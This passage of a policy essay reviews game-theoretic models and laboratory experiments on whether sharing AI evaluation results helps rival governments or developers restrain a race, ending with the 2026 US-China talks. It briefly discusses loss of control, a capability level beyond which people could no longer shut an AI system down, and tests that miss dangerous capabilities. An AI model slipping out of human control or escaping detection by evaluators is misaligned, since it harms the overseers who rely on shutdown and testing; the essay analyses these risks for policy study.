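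Learning how large the danger is to everyone has different effects from learning one's own share of it. When p is either 0.03 or 0.09 and the treaty is binding, the test is worth 0.2 to each state, and neither has a reason to object to the result. The effect is less clear when countries can free ride. *Systematic Uncertainty in Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Kolstad, 2007) studied uncertainty common to all countries and found that learning could make the stable treaty larger or smaller, depending on the costs and benefits. *Learning and International Environmental Agreements* (Kolstad and Ulph, 2008) compared countries that learn before joining, after joining but before choosing their emissions, or never, and found that learning generally lowered the welfare a treaty could achieve. *The Role of Uncertainty and Learning for the Success of International Climate Agreements*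 (Finus and Pintassilgo, 2013), however, traced the harm mainly to learning about the distribution of benefits rather than their overall level, and found that payments between countries could reduce it.

These are all theoretical models, built for problems in which many countries each contribute a little. They suggest that the effect of sharing AI test results depends on what the test measures. Both governments learn mostly about a shared danger when a test measures whether a type of model slips out of human control. But if a test measures whether a model can break into the control software of one country's power grid, they learn which of them would suffer more, and the less exposed government might then lose interest in a common rule.

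### Information about rivals' capabilities

Besides information about danger, evaluations show how advanced a rival's model is, and knowing this can change behaviour even if everyone already agrees about the danger.

The standard model comes from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), in which several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, which is capability minus s, wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster that gives every team a payoff of 0. If the AI works, the winner gets 1 and the other teams get 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 1, a rival's success is as bad for a team as a disaster.

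With two teams, the safety level depends on what they know:

- If neither knows any capability, including its own, both choose μ/(2e).
- If each knows only its own capability x, it chooses x/(1 + e).
- If both know both capabilities, the leader chooses Δ/e, where Δ is its lead.

In each case safety cannot go above 1. The formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| Enmity e | Maximum capability μ | No information | Own capability only | Both capabilities |
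| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.5 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

When both capabilities are public, the danger comes from close races, because a leader must cut safety to stay ahead unless its lead is large. When each team knows only its own capability, weak teams take the risks, so a reckless winner is likely only if both teams are weak. If μ is large, this happens less often than a close race, so public information is more dangerous. If enmity is low and μ is small, public information is safer.

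Armstrong and colleagues find that risk is always lowest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Governments could not choose this option, because secrecy can hide a rival's capability from a state but not the state's own. In practice, the choice is between states knowing only their own capability and knowing their rivals' as well (the last two columns). The difference in risk between these two is smaller, and either can be safer. The model also doesn't let teams negotiate, or see a rival speed up and react.

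*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to a model of a race between two states, so the better performer does not always win. A parameter m, the decisiveness of the race, determines how much a small lead raises the chance of winning. A lead of 0.1 gives a 62% chance of winning if m is 5, 73% if m is 10 and 99% if m is 50. More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a small cut in safety then greatly improves a state's chance of winning.

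Whether public or private capabilities are safer also depends on luck. In the paper's main simulation, with μ = 1.44 and enmity of 0.9, public capabilities are safer when m is below about 6 and more dangerous above it. In a close race with public capabilities, a fall in m quickly reduces what either state can gain by cutting safety, so both become more careful. States respond more slowly when capabilities are private. Emery-Xu and colleagues associate low decisiveness with new fields and early research, and high decisiveness with technologies that improve on existing ones. By this reasoning, the fact that frontier models are mostly improved versions of earlier models suggests high decisiveness, though nobody has measured it.

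In the main version of the model, only the winner's safety matters. When the loser can also cause a disaster, as in the two-state model, each state chooses less safety because it receives less of the benefit. With no information, enmity of 0.9 and equal contributions from both states, each chooses 45% less safety than in the main version, unless it would have chosen the maximum there. Multiple risky deployments therefore make the race more dangerous in all three information scenarios.

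The paper's historical cases fit the predictions. In 1957 Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force privately expected hundreds of Soviet missiles by 1959, and the United States hurried to close a gap that did not exist. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles to the Soviet Union's 4, and by 1965 it had more than 1,000. Credible information about Soviet missile numbers might have prevented this buildup. The launch of Sputnik, also in 1957, sped up the space race by revealing that it was close. The United States had given its satellite programme low priority, but it launched a satellite within about four months. South Africa built six nuclear weapons in secret without setting off a regional race.

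These cases illustrate the model but are weak evidence for it, because each combination of secrecy and gap has one main example and the examples differ in many other ways. The missile race, for instance, was more about numbers of weapons than about an accident that would hurt both sides. A wide gap may not always reduce the risk, either. In *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a moderately hostile state that is behind uses a risky technology only if it catches up with the leader. But Emery-Xu and colleagues report that in this line of work a larger gap raises the risk when enmity is high.

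Evaluations can't easily show how dangerous a model is without also showing how capable it is. If a developer reports that its model broke into nine out of ten practice networks, a rival learns something about the danger and also how far behind its own model is. Sharing only whether a model has crossed an agreed threshold would reveal less about the gap, but a rival whose model is below the threshold would still learn that it is behind.

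Even so, information that makes a race more dangerous can make an agreement easier to reach. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) extends the model of Armstrong and colleagues by letting firms pledge part of their winnings to good causes if all of them sign. The pledge narrows the gap between winning and losing, so the firms choose more safety. Suppose the leader in a close race would choose a safety level of 0.5, and values a donated dollar at 60 cents. If it pledges 62.5% of the prize, it can raise safety to 1 without fear of losing. The prize is then worth 0.75 to the leader instead of 1, but there is no risk of disaster, so its expected payoff rises from 0.5 to 0.75.

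Bova and colleagues find that firms that know each other's capabilities often accept such a pledge more readily than firms that don't, though high enmity can reverse this. Learning their shares of the harm had the opposite effect on the two states, because one of them saw that it could do well without a treaty. In the firms' case, a disaster would hurt everyone equally, and even the leader wants to escape a close race. The pledge has been worked out for companies, and it would be much harder to design between states, since a state cannot easily donate a military advantage.

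### Three regions of hazard

In the models above, each party chooses once. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, two firms choose their speeds continuously and respond to each other. Speed ranges from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing). A safety threshold, such as the state of alignment research, rises at a speed g between 0 and 1. A catastrophe can happen only while the more advanced firm's capability is above the threshold. "Pacing" means staying level with the threshold. A firm's profits grow at rate α with its own capability and shrink at a smaller rate β with its rival's.

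Whether pacing can last depends on the effective hazard, the constant rate of catastrophe that would give endless racing the same value as the true, changing rate does. The lower cutoff is (1 − g)(α − β), the extra profit growth when both firms race instead of pacing. If the effective hazard is below this, both firms prefer racing together to pacing together, and no equilibrium keeps them pacing. The higher cutoff is (1 − g)α, the extra growth a firm gets from racing if its rival races regardless. Above it, endless racing is no longer an equilibrium, because a firm would rather slow down for a while even against a rival that never does. Between the two cutoffs, both firms would rather pace but racing is also an equilibrium, so they face an assurance problem.

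With α = 2, β = 1, g = 0.5 and a discount rate of 3, values the paper uses in one of its examples, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. The payoffs below are for a constant hazard, relative to each firm's initial rate of profit:

| Hazard | Both pace | Both race | What can last |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 | 0.40 | 0.43 | Racing |
| 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.36 | Either |
| 1.2 | 0.40 | 0.31 | Pacing |

The firms in the model know the hazard from the start, so the effect of a public finding has to be inferred by comparing the regions and is not a result of the paper. If the firms had believed the hazard to be 0.3 and a test showed that it was 0.8, pacing would become possible, but they could also go on racing. One of the paper's examples shows why a firm in this region would not slow down on its own. A firm with a small lead gets 0.340 if it paces until its rival catches up and then races, and 0.345 if it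 never slows down. The evidence would have to come with some reason to expect the rival to slow down too, such as a joint announcement. If the test showed a hazard of 1.2, the firms would need less help, because endless racing would no longer be an equilibrium.

Good news about the hazard could end restraint in two ways. If two firms are pacing and learn that the hazard is 0.3, they start racing and both earn more, but everyone else might be worse off because the firms count only their own profits. If the firms had instead believed the hazard was 1.2 and learn that it is 0.8, racing becomes an equilibrium again and could lower their payoffs from 0.40 to 0.36. This resembles the harmful test in the two-state model, except that the firms can avoid the loss if each expects the other to keep pacing.

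A finding of serious danger may also lead to restraint only if it comes early. If the frontier is already far above the safety threshold, firms would lose too much growth and face too much continued risk by waiting for safety to catch up, because in this model existing systems stay dangerous during a pause. They then race even in the regions where pacing could have lasted from a safer start. Faster safety research lowers both cutoffs. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.75 in the example, they fall to 0.25 and 0.5, and a hazard of 0.3 is enough to make pacing possible.

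### Hidden capabilities and late detection

Developers use their newest models internally before they release them. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* models this with a fixed lag L between developing a capability and deploying it. A rival sees the capability only when it is deployed, which is also when it starts to produce profits and risk. A firm that breaks a pacing agreement can therefore race unseen for a period L and build a lead of L(1 − g). Its rival then starts racing too, but never catches up because both have the same top speed.

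Below the lower cutoff, no agreement to pace can last, whatever the lag L. Above the upper cutoff, pacing can last at every lag. Between the two, it can last only if L is short enough. For the example, the paper's formula gives a longest workable lag of 0.09 at a constant hazard of 0.6, 0.35 at 0.8 and 0.61 at 0.9. A lag of 0.35 is how long a firm would have to race to double its profits if its rival stood still. Agreements can therefore last under more secrecy when the technology is more dangerous. Racing by both firms remains an equilibrium at every lag, so openness makes pacing possible but does not guarantee it.

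This is consistent with the finding that public capabilities can make a race more dangerous, because the models differ in how competitors can respond to the information. In the models of Armstrong and colleagues and of Emery-Xu and colleagues, competitors can respond only by choosing how much safety to give up. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can make their own restraint depend on their rival's, which requires seeing what the rival is doing. Two states without an agreement might therefore have good reason to be careful about revealing how close they are. Once they have agreed to hold back, they need that information, including for models that neither has released. The paper suggests that it could come from outside evaluators working inside the companies, such as METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models.

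However, faster detection does not help at every stage. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that advance at the same speed until they choose to stop permanently. Risk comes from pushing the frontier forward, so it ends when both have stopped. If a firm learns of its rival's stop only after a long delay, the firm that stops first falls behind while the danger continues. When the average delay is long enough, there is an equilibrium in which neither firm ever stops and a catastrophe is certain. When detection is fast enough, both firms stop in every equilibrium, though each would prefer to stop second.

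Each firm may also suspect that the other will never stop. When trust is low, they race until the catastrophe in every equilibrium. When trust is intermediate, stopping at once and racing to the end can both be equilibria, and better detection can do harm. A firm then loses little by continuing until it has confirmed that the other has stopped, and if both wait for confirmation, neither stops early. Stopping first becomes safe again only when detection is faster still, because the rival sees the stop and follows almost at once.

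## How much uncertainty must be removed before rivals cooperate

In the two-state examples, a test revealed the danger exactly. Real evaluations leave some uncertainty. The second premise in the case for sharing, that tests remove enough uncertainty, therefore depends on how much rivals can tolerate and still cooperate. Nobody has measured this for governments and AI. The closest evidence comes from laboratory games, mostly about climate change, in which groups had to cooperate to avoid a catastrophe.

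### Games with a catastrophe threshold

Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, had 400 students at the University of Magdeburg play in groups of ten. Each player had €11 and could buy up to ten cheap chips at €0.10 and up to ten expensive ones at €1. Every chip bought paid each player in the group €0.05, but if the group bought fewer than 150 chips, each player lost €15. The group could buy only 100 cheap chips, so to reach 150 the players had to divide at least 50 expensive ones among themselves. They first proposed a group target and made individual pledges, none of them binding, and then decided once how many chips to buy.

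Ten groups played each of four versions. The loss was either €15 or an unknown amount between €10 and €20, and the threshold was either 150 chips or an unknown number between 100 and 200, with every value equally likely. A computerised wheel set the unknown values after the players had paid.

| What players did not know | Groups certain to avoid catastrophe | Average number of chips bought |
| --- | --- | --- |
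| Nothing | 8 of 10 | 150.9 |
| Size of the loss | 10 of 10 | 155.5 |
| Threshold | 0 of 10 | 77.2 |
| Both | 0 of 10 | 79.9 |

When the threshold was unknown, only four of the twenty groups bought enough chips to have any chance of avoiding catastrophe, and their chance was at most 20%. Players who didn't know the threshold pledged slightly more than those who did, about 16 chips each instead of 15. But roughly four in five of them then bought fewer chips than they had pledged, compared with one in fifty of the players who knew the threshold.

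In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) used the same game to find out how narrow the range had to be. The loss was always €15, and every range was centred on 150.

| Possible thresholds | Result for ten groups |
| --- | --- |
| 150 | 8 avoided catastrophe |
| 145–155 | 4 were certain to avoid it, and the other 6 had at least a 30% chance |
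| 140–160 | None avoided it |
| 135–165 | None avoided it |
| 100–200 | 1 had a 7% chance of avoiding it |

The results in the first and last rows match those from 2012 and may come from the same groups. The new finding is that cooperation failed suddenly when the range widened from ten chips to twenty.

### Why an unknown threshold did more harm than an unknown loss

The sudden failure follows from what one more chip is worth to its buyer. Suppose the threshold is between 100 and 200 and the group has already bought 100 chips. Each further chip lowers the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point, which is worth €0.15 to the buyer, and returns another €0.05. A selfish player won't buy an expensive chip for €1, although it is worth €2 to the group, so the players face a prisoner's dilemma. If the range is instead 145–155, each chip within it lowers the chance of catastrophe by ten points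 and is worth €1.55 to the buyer. Each player then wants to contribute if the others do, as in an assurance problem.

The dividing line is a range of 15.8 chips. This is the €15 loss divided by €0.95, the net cost of an expensive chip after the €0.05 it pays back. Cooperation can therefore withstand more uncertainty when the loss is larger. In theory, a €95 loss would sustain cooperation even with a range of 100 to 200 chips. The narrow range that worked in the laboratory can't be applied directly to AI, where the loss could be much larger relative to the cost of restraint.

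Not knowing the size of the loss did no harm because every possible value led to the same decision. If the threshold is 150 and the nine others buy fifteen chips each, a player who buys none saves €6 but loses €0.75 in payments from the missing chips and causes the catastrophe, which costs at least €10. Barrett's *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* describes this as nature itself enforcing the agreement. But if the loss could have been below €5.25, finding out its size might have changed what players did. In the two-state model, the two governments' estimates of L were on opposite sides of such a cutoff.

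### Later experiments

In a similar game in *On the Provision of Public Goods with Probabilistic and Ambiguous Thresholds* (Dannenberg, Löschel and colleagues, 2014), groups always succeeded when they knew the threshold. They did worst when they knew neither the threshold nor the odds of its possible values. Other studies found no significant difference between known and unknown odds, according to a review in *Collective action within an environment of unknown unknowns*. Governments have no agreed odds for AI, so the version with unknown odds is the closer match.

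*Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) reports the experiment most like an evaluation that arrives during a race. In it, 240 people in Australia played in groups of six. Each player had $40 and could contribute up to $4 in each of ten rounds. If the group's total fell short of a threshold, each player lost 90% of the money they had left. Some groups knew that the threshold was $120, and the others knew only that it was between $0 and $240. Before round six, some of the groups that knew only the range received an unexpected warning that narrowed it.

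Groups that knew the threshold had a 90% chance of avoiding catastrophe on average, compared with 42% for groups given no further information. Narrowing the range to $84–156 made no real difference (38%), while narrowing it to $108–132 raised the chance to 61%. Players clearly contributed more after the narrower warning, but with only ten groups in each version, the rise from 42% to 61% could be due to luck. Only two of the ten groups given that warning contributed the $132 that would have guaranteed their safety, although this would have cost each player just $2 more than a fair share of $120.

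The 42% is also a better result than it looks. Complete safety would have cost these groups all their money. They contributed $101 on average, close to the $107 that would have maximised their joint earnings and far above the $11 that theory predicts for selfish players. When people can watch one another over several rounds, a wide range seems to harm cooperation less than it did in the one-shot games.

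A field experiment suggests that people can cooperate without being sure that a danger is real. In *Cooperation in the face of thresholds, risk, and uncertainty*, Rocha, Schill and colleagues (2020) had 256 Colombian fishers share a simulated fish stock in groups of four. In some groups, a climate event could slow the stock's recovery whenever it fell below 28 fish. The fishers took fewer fish when they faced this danger, and cooperation did not break down even when they did not know the odds of the event. This result is sometimes taken as a challenge to Barrett and Dannenberg's finding, but it is compatible with it because the fishers always knew where the threshold would be and were unsure only whether it would apply.

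### Does AI risk have such a threshold?

Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, applies the threshold games to frontier AI and argues that cooperation collapses when either the location of a threshold or its consequences are uncertain. The 2012 results support this only for uncertainty about the location. Mengesha also blames uncertainty about how others will respond, and proposes that developers and governments file their plans for various emergencies in advance. This might help in an assurance problem, where each party would cooperate if it were sure the others would. But when the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips, a selfish player would refuse to buy expensive chips even if certain that everyone else would buy them.

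AI evaluations mostly reduce uncertainty about how capable a model is, not about how capable it must be to cause a disaster. A capability test is like counting chips in the chip game, where players knew how many they had but not how many they needed. If a model breaks into nine out of ten practice networks, testers still know little about the dangerous level of capability, which also depends on who gets the model and how well others defend themselves. A test can sometimes raise the lower end of the range in which that level might fall. If a model fails at every step of an attack despite strong elicitation, it is probably still below the dangerous level.

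Some AI dangers may have no threshold. Harm from fraud probably grows gradually as models improve and more people use them. Loss of control is more likely to have a threshold, since there may be a level of capability above which people could no longer shut a system down. But that level would move as safety research advanced, as it does in Fudenberg and Koh's model. One developer might also cross it alone, whereas in the game the chips of all ten players counted towards one total.

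Without a threshold, the problem resembles the chip game with a wide range. A state that holds back gives up more than it gains, but less than the two states gain together, as in the two-state model at p = 0.07.

Evidence about which deployment creates the risk could change this even if the total risk stayed the same. Suppose both states know that two deployments together carry a 14% risk, but not whether the first or the second creates it. If the two possibilities are equally likely, each deployment adds seven percentage points on average, so both states deploy and get −0.4 each. A test that showed which deployment creates the risk would let them do better. If it is the first, each state prefers to hold back if the other does, which is the weakest-effort pattern. If it is the second, one state can safely deploy and get 1 while the other holds back and gets 0, though they may fight over which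 one deploys.

Governments could also agree on a threshold of their own. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), an opinion piece republished by the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, supports a reference band that starts at 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ computing operations for training, combined with advanced capabilities. Such a threshold can show which models need closer scrutiny, but crossing it doesn't cause a catastrophe, so it lacks the automatic punishment of the games. Barrett and Dannenberg suggest that climate negotiators wanted science to set their threshold because a political one would not be credible. When nature provides no clear threshold, states have to impose the penalty themselves. Under the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, they did this by restricting trade with countries outside it.

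### An AI race with human players

The threshold games offer no prize for being ahead. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment in which pairs of people recruited online raced for one, and 340 people completed it. Each person ran a company and chose Safe or Unsafe development in every round. Safe moved the company forward one step, while Unsafe moved it one and a half steps and gave a higher immediate payoff. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. The company ahead at the end won 100 points, and the two split the prize if they tied.

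Unsafe choices also increased the risk that a player who won or tied would lose everything earned in the race. For a player who always chose Unsafe, this risk reached 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version. The players could see each other's moves and progress.

Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered the prediction that people would choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but they found practically no difference. Participants' general willingness to take risks did not predict their choices. The researchers added the 10% version later, and its results are hard to interpret. They report a significant difference from the two riskier versions, but the paper is inconsistent about the direction. According to a figure caption, people chose Unsafe more often at the higher risks, but according to the discussion, they chose it less often.

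The size of the prize may explain why maximum risks of 60% and 90% produced the same behaviour. In a nine-round race against a rival who always plays Safe, a player who also always plays Safe gets half the prize plus 9 points, or 59 in all. Choosing Unsafe just once wins the whole prize, but with a 6.7% risk of losing everything if the maximum risk is 60% and a 10% risk if it is 90%. The expected payoffs are about 103 and 99 respectively, so the incentive to choose Unsafe is almost the same.

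The effect in the paper's title comes from an exploratory analysis and is weak. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, players who were further ahead were less likely to choose Unsafe, but this was barely significant in one full statistical model (p = 0.048) and not significant in the other (p = 0.113). The rival's last move mattered more: in the same two models, the odds that a player who had just chosen Safe would switch to Unsafe were 80 to 90% higher if the rival had just chosen Unsafe. In the preregistered type of analysis, the effect of the rival's move was smaller and narrowly missed significance.

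The experiment gives some reason to doubt that news of greater danger will slow a race for a large prize. But it did not test the effect of shared evidence about a common danger, because the risk fell only on the player who took it and the players could not negotiate. It also had no version in which players' moves were hidden from each other, so it can't show whether seeing a rival cut corners made players less careful.

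### When a moratorium would suit both states

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) use a theoretical model to examine how bad a catastrophe would have to be before rival states preferred a moratorium on superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human performance in almost every economically relevant field. The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed. Two of the researchers are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on developing superintelligence until it can be done safely.

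In the model, a frontrunner and a laggard each choose to race or to pause. A safe win is worth 1, and a safe loss is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. If a racing state wins, it has a 15% chance of losing control of its AI, which harms both states by an amount C. A pausing state takes no such risk but is slower. Technological uncertainty (σ) determines how much a lead matters. When σ is low, the more capable state nearly always wins.

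The model has four "worlds":

- In Preemption, both states race.
- In Trust, each prefers to pause if the other does, but both may race out of mistrust.
- In Subversion, the frontrunner pauses and the laggard races to overtake it.
- In Safe Harmony, the only stable outcome is that both pause.

For two equally capable states, the paper's formulas give these boundaries:

| Winner's advantage W | Uncertainty σ | Preemption | Trust | Safe Harmony |
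| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.1 | C below 1.6 | 1.6–8.9 | Above 8.9 |
| 1 | 0.2 | C below 0.8 | 0.8–2.2 | Above 2.2 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | C below 0.8 | 0.8–5.9 | Above 5.9 |

Subversion occurs only when one state is ahead of the other. With W = 1, σ = 0.1 and a gap of 0.2, which is slightly more than the laggard can make up by racing, subversion occurs when C is between 1.4 and 3.6. Both states race when C is lower and pause when it is higher.

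A smaller winner's advantage makes a pause easier because losing is less harmful. More technological uncertainty also makes it easier, just as less decisive races are usually safer in the model of Emery-Xu and colleagues. Removing uncertainty can therefore make cooperation harder. At C = 1, for example, two equal states are in Trust when σ is 0.2 but in Preemption when it is 0.1. Evidence moves the states towards a pause if it raises their estimate of C, but away from one if it makes the winner easier to predict.

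Roussel and colleagues describe σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible. In their formulas, however, one of the two states always wins, so σ measures luck in the race. A state that pauses can still win and collect the full prize, so a moratorium in this model gives up none of the benefits of superintelligence. The model also uses one number for both the danger of racing and the speed gained by it, so it can't show what would happen if a test showed only that racing was more dangerous.

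Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived harm of losing control is rising and cite open letters, American polls and the creation of government safety institutes. These are better evidence of what experts and the Western public believe than of what Chinese leaders believe.

### From Geneva to the talks of May 2026

In one case, evidence of AI capability may have changed what the American and Chinese governments were willing to discuss. In 2023 Xi Jinping seemed serious about an emergency channel for AI. But four people who attended talks in Geneva in 2024 told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and turned the conversation to export controls. Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, told the newspaper that Chinese officials naturally see American proposals to restrict a technology as a trap. The two governments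 still agreed that November to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons.

The Trump administration at first showed little interest in continuing, according to Sullivan. In spring 2026, Anthropic kept its new model Claude Mythos Preview from general release because of its capabilities, which included breaking into computer systems. Before Trump's visit to China in May, the two sides quietly discussed reviving the emergency channel. Officials told the Los Angeles Times that shared alarm over Mythos had prompted the discussions. The governments agreed that month to hold talks on AI.

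The timing and the officials' own explanation support the claim that evidence of capability moved the two governments. The support is stronger for Washington, where Sullivan saw attitudes change within weeks. For Beijing it rests largely on what Americans said about Chinese views, and there are several other plausible explanations:

- The summit was due anyway, and a communication channel is a cheap result for two leaders to announce.
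- China may have wanted concessions. Daniel Remler, who took part in the Geneva talks for the State Department, told the newspaper that many Chinese technologists were impressed by Mythos "to the point of despair". A country that believes it is losing a race has reason to want limits on the leader, whatever it thinks of the danger.
- The subject had changed. Mythos was alarming mainly as a cyberweapon, while the worry that the Chinese delegation dismissed in Geneva was loss of control. In May Treasury Secretary Bessent spoke of a protocol to keep the most advanced models away from terrorists and other rogue actors, according to GCSP, and two rivals can want that without trusting each other.
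- Views may have been converging already. GCSP points to rules and risk frameworks in several countries that cover similar extreme dangers, and the nuclear agreement of 2024 came well before Mythos.

Mythos probably affected the timing of the talks and Washington's interest in them. There is much less reason to think it changed Beijing's view of runaway AI, and none of the reported proposals required either state to hold back a model. The alarm also began with a company's decision about its own product and spread without the governments exchanging any test results. Dramatic evidence can therefore reach a rival without formal sharing, but we can't tell from this case whether a less dramatic result, shared in confidence, would have had any effect.

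## What an evaluation can and cannot say about risk

To use the two-state model, a government would need a value for p, the probability that one deployment causes a catastrophe. Evaluations measure how a model performs on certain tasks under certain conditions, not p itself, so someone has to estimate how likely that performance is to lead to catastrophe. Whether evaluations remove enough uncertainty to change a government's decision depends partly on how much of this estimate rests on measurement rather than judgement.

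### From a test score to a probability

A capability test covers only what a model can do. If the worry is that people will use it to attack computer networks, the probability of a catastrophe also depends on who has access to the model, how many of those people intend serious harm, how often safeguards stop them, and how much damage a successful attack does.

An example with invented numbers shows how much the risk depends on factors that a capability test doesn't measure. Suppose 200 groups a year would try to use the model for a very destructive attack, 5% of them would get past its safeguards, 20% of those would succeed, and 1% of the successes would cause a catastrophe. The expected number of catastrophes is 200 × 0.05 × 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.02 a year, so p is about 0.02. Only the 20% could come from a capability test. Doubling the other three figures raises the expected number to 0.16 and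 p to about 0.15. So with the same test score, the risk could be low enough that both states gain by deploying or high enough that neither would deploy.

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) does a calculation of this kind for cyberattacks. For each type of attack, it multiplies the number of attempts a year by the chance of success and the harm per success, and compares the results with and without AI. It then adjusts for how the developer releases the model. Public access through the developer's servers counts as 1, restricted access counts as less than 1, and published weights can count as more than 1 because users can remove the safeguards.

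The main evidence about capability is a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. No model released before 2026 completed it. GPT-5.5 completed it in two of ten attempts and Claude Mythos Preview in six of ten. These success rates are imprecise, since two successes in ten are compatible with a true rate from 3% to 56%.

Anterola and colleagues took their baseline for the damage cybercrime would do without AI from an outside estimate of about $500 billion a year, with a 90% range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. They chose most of the other inputs themselves, including the number of attempts and the effect of restricted access. Their central figures imply that public access to a model like Mythos would add roughly $67 billion of harm a year. To keep the added harm below $1 billion, the developer would have to reduce exposure to about 1.5% of its level under public access, a figure Anterola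 and colleagues call illustrative. Their finding that public access would add more than $1 billion of harm holds across the whole range for baseline damage, but their conclusion about restricted access depends on their own assumptions. They gave no number for biological weapons because they found the evidence too thin.

It is harder to infer harm from test results when a danger has no record of past incidents. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) notes that testers can't directly test whether an amateur could build a biological weapon with a model's help. They use proxy tasks instead, such as checking whether the model helps people pass a multiple-choice exam on the subject. Estimates of loss-of-control risk can't draw on counts of criminals, so testers would have to estimate what the model itself tends to do in situations that have never occurred.

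### How often tests find a dangerous capability

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, model mathematically how often tests detect dangerous capabilities. They believe they were the first to formalise such tests inside a model of AI development. In their model, danger is a single scale from 0 to 10, and each test checks for one level. A test never detects a level above the AI system's true level, but it can miss a level the system has reached. The testers' estimate is the highest level detected, so it can be too low but never too high.

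Suppose the testers want to know whether a model has crossed a threshold. If its true level is x units above the threshold, the probability that they miss the crossing is e^(−kx), where k is the sensitivity of the tests. They miss a model one unit above the threshold 14% of the time when k = 2 and 61% of the time when k = 0.5.

In the paper's main example, the threshold is 5 and models become more dangerous by one unit per period. These two values of k reproduce its results. The sensitive tests detect the crossing after half a period on average. The weaker ones take about one and a half periods when they detect it, and in 8% of cases they haven't detected it by the time the model reaches level 10.

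The results get much worse if testing is thin at high levels of danger. Suppose k drops to 0.1 above level 6, perhaps because nobody has had time to design harder tests. The probability of missing the crossing altogether rises to 9% with the sensitive tests and to 41% with the weaker ones. If the threshold is 8 instead of 5, the probability is 82% with either set of tests. Bova, Di Stefano and Han therefore recommend splitting a testing budget between the dangers that current models are approaching and more severe ones. Testers who look only for the severe dangers would not see models getting closer to them.

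Competition could cause a gap between estimated and true danger. In one simulation, developers invest heavily in tests at first, then cut back as the rewards for new models grow. The estimates follow the true danger closely at first, but suddenly fall behind just after models cross the threshold. In this case, accurate estimates for earlier models would give governments false confidence.

Nobody knows the value of k for real tests. Bova, Di Stefano and Han looked at evaluations by METR and Apollo Research, another testing organisation, and concluded that they could not easily work out sensitivities from the published results, partly because real tests can give false alarms, which their model leaves out.

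A test can measure a capability correctly and still raise a false alarm about risk. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) cites the researcher Righetti's argument that a model that fails a dangerous-capability test is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes isn't necessarily dangerous. A model may answer difficult biology questions and still be unable to help a beginner make a weapon. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) is more cautious about treating a failed test as evidence of safety, because current tests generally can't rule out a harmful capability. Righetti's argument depends on strong elicitation, meaning a thorough effort by testers to draw out what the model can do.

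### What an imperfect test is worth to two states

In the two-state model, let p again be 0.02 or 0.14 with equal probability. A perfect test was worth 0.9 to each state. Now suppose the test raises an alarm 60% of the time when p is 0.14 and 10% of the time when p is 0.02. Both states see the result and know these rates.

The test raises an alarm with probability 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.35. After an alarm:

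- the probability of high danger is 0.30 / 0.35 = 0.86
- the expected p is 0.86 × 0.14 + 0.14 × 0.02 = 0.123
- both states hold back, because 0.123 is above 0.10.

With no alarm, which has a probability of 0.65:

- the probability of high danger is 0.20 / 0.65 = 0.31
- the expected p is 0.31 × 0.14 + 0.69 × 0.02 = 0.057
- both states deploy and expect 1 − 20 × 0.057 = −0.14 each.

With the test, each state gets 0.35 × 0 + 0.65 × (−0.14) = −0.09 on average. Each got −0.6 without it, so the test is worth 0.51 to each state.

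A less sensitive test can be worth nothing. Both states would deploy without a test, so a test helps only if an alarm makes them stop. They stop only if the expected p after an alarm exceeds 0.10, which requires the probability of high danger to be above two thirds. With a 10% false alarm rate, the detection rate must be above 20%. Below that, both states deploy even after an alarm.

| Detection rate | False alarms | Chance of high danger after an alarm | Chance of high danger after no alarm | Value with separate decisions | Value with a binding joint decision |
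| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 15% | 10% | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0 | 0 |
| 30% | 10% | 0.75 | 0.44 | 0.24 | 0 |
| 60% | 10% | 0.86 | 0.31 | 0.51 | 0 |
| 90% | 10% | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.78 | 0.18 |
| 100% | 0% | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.90 | 0.30 |

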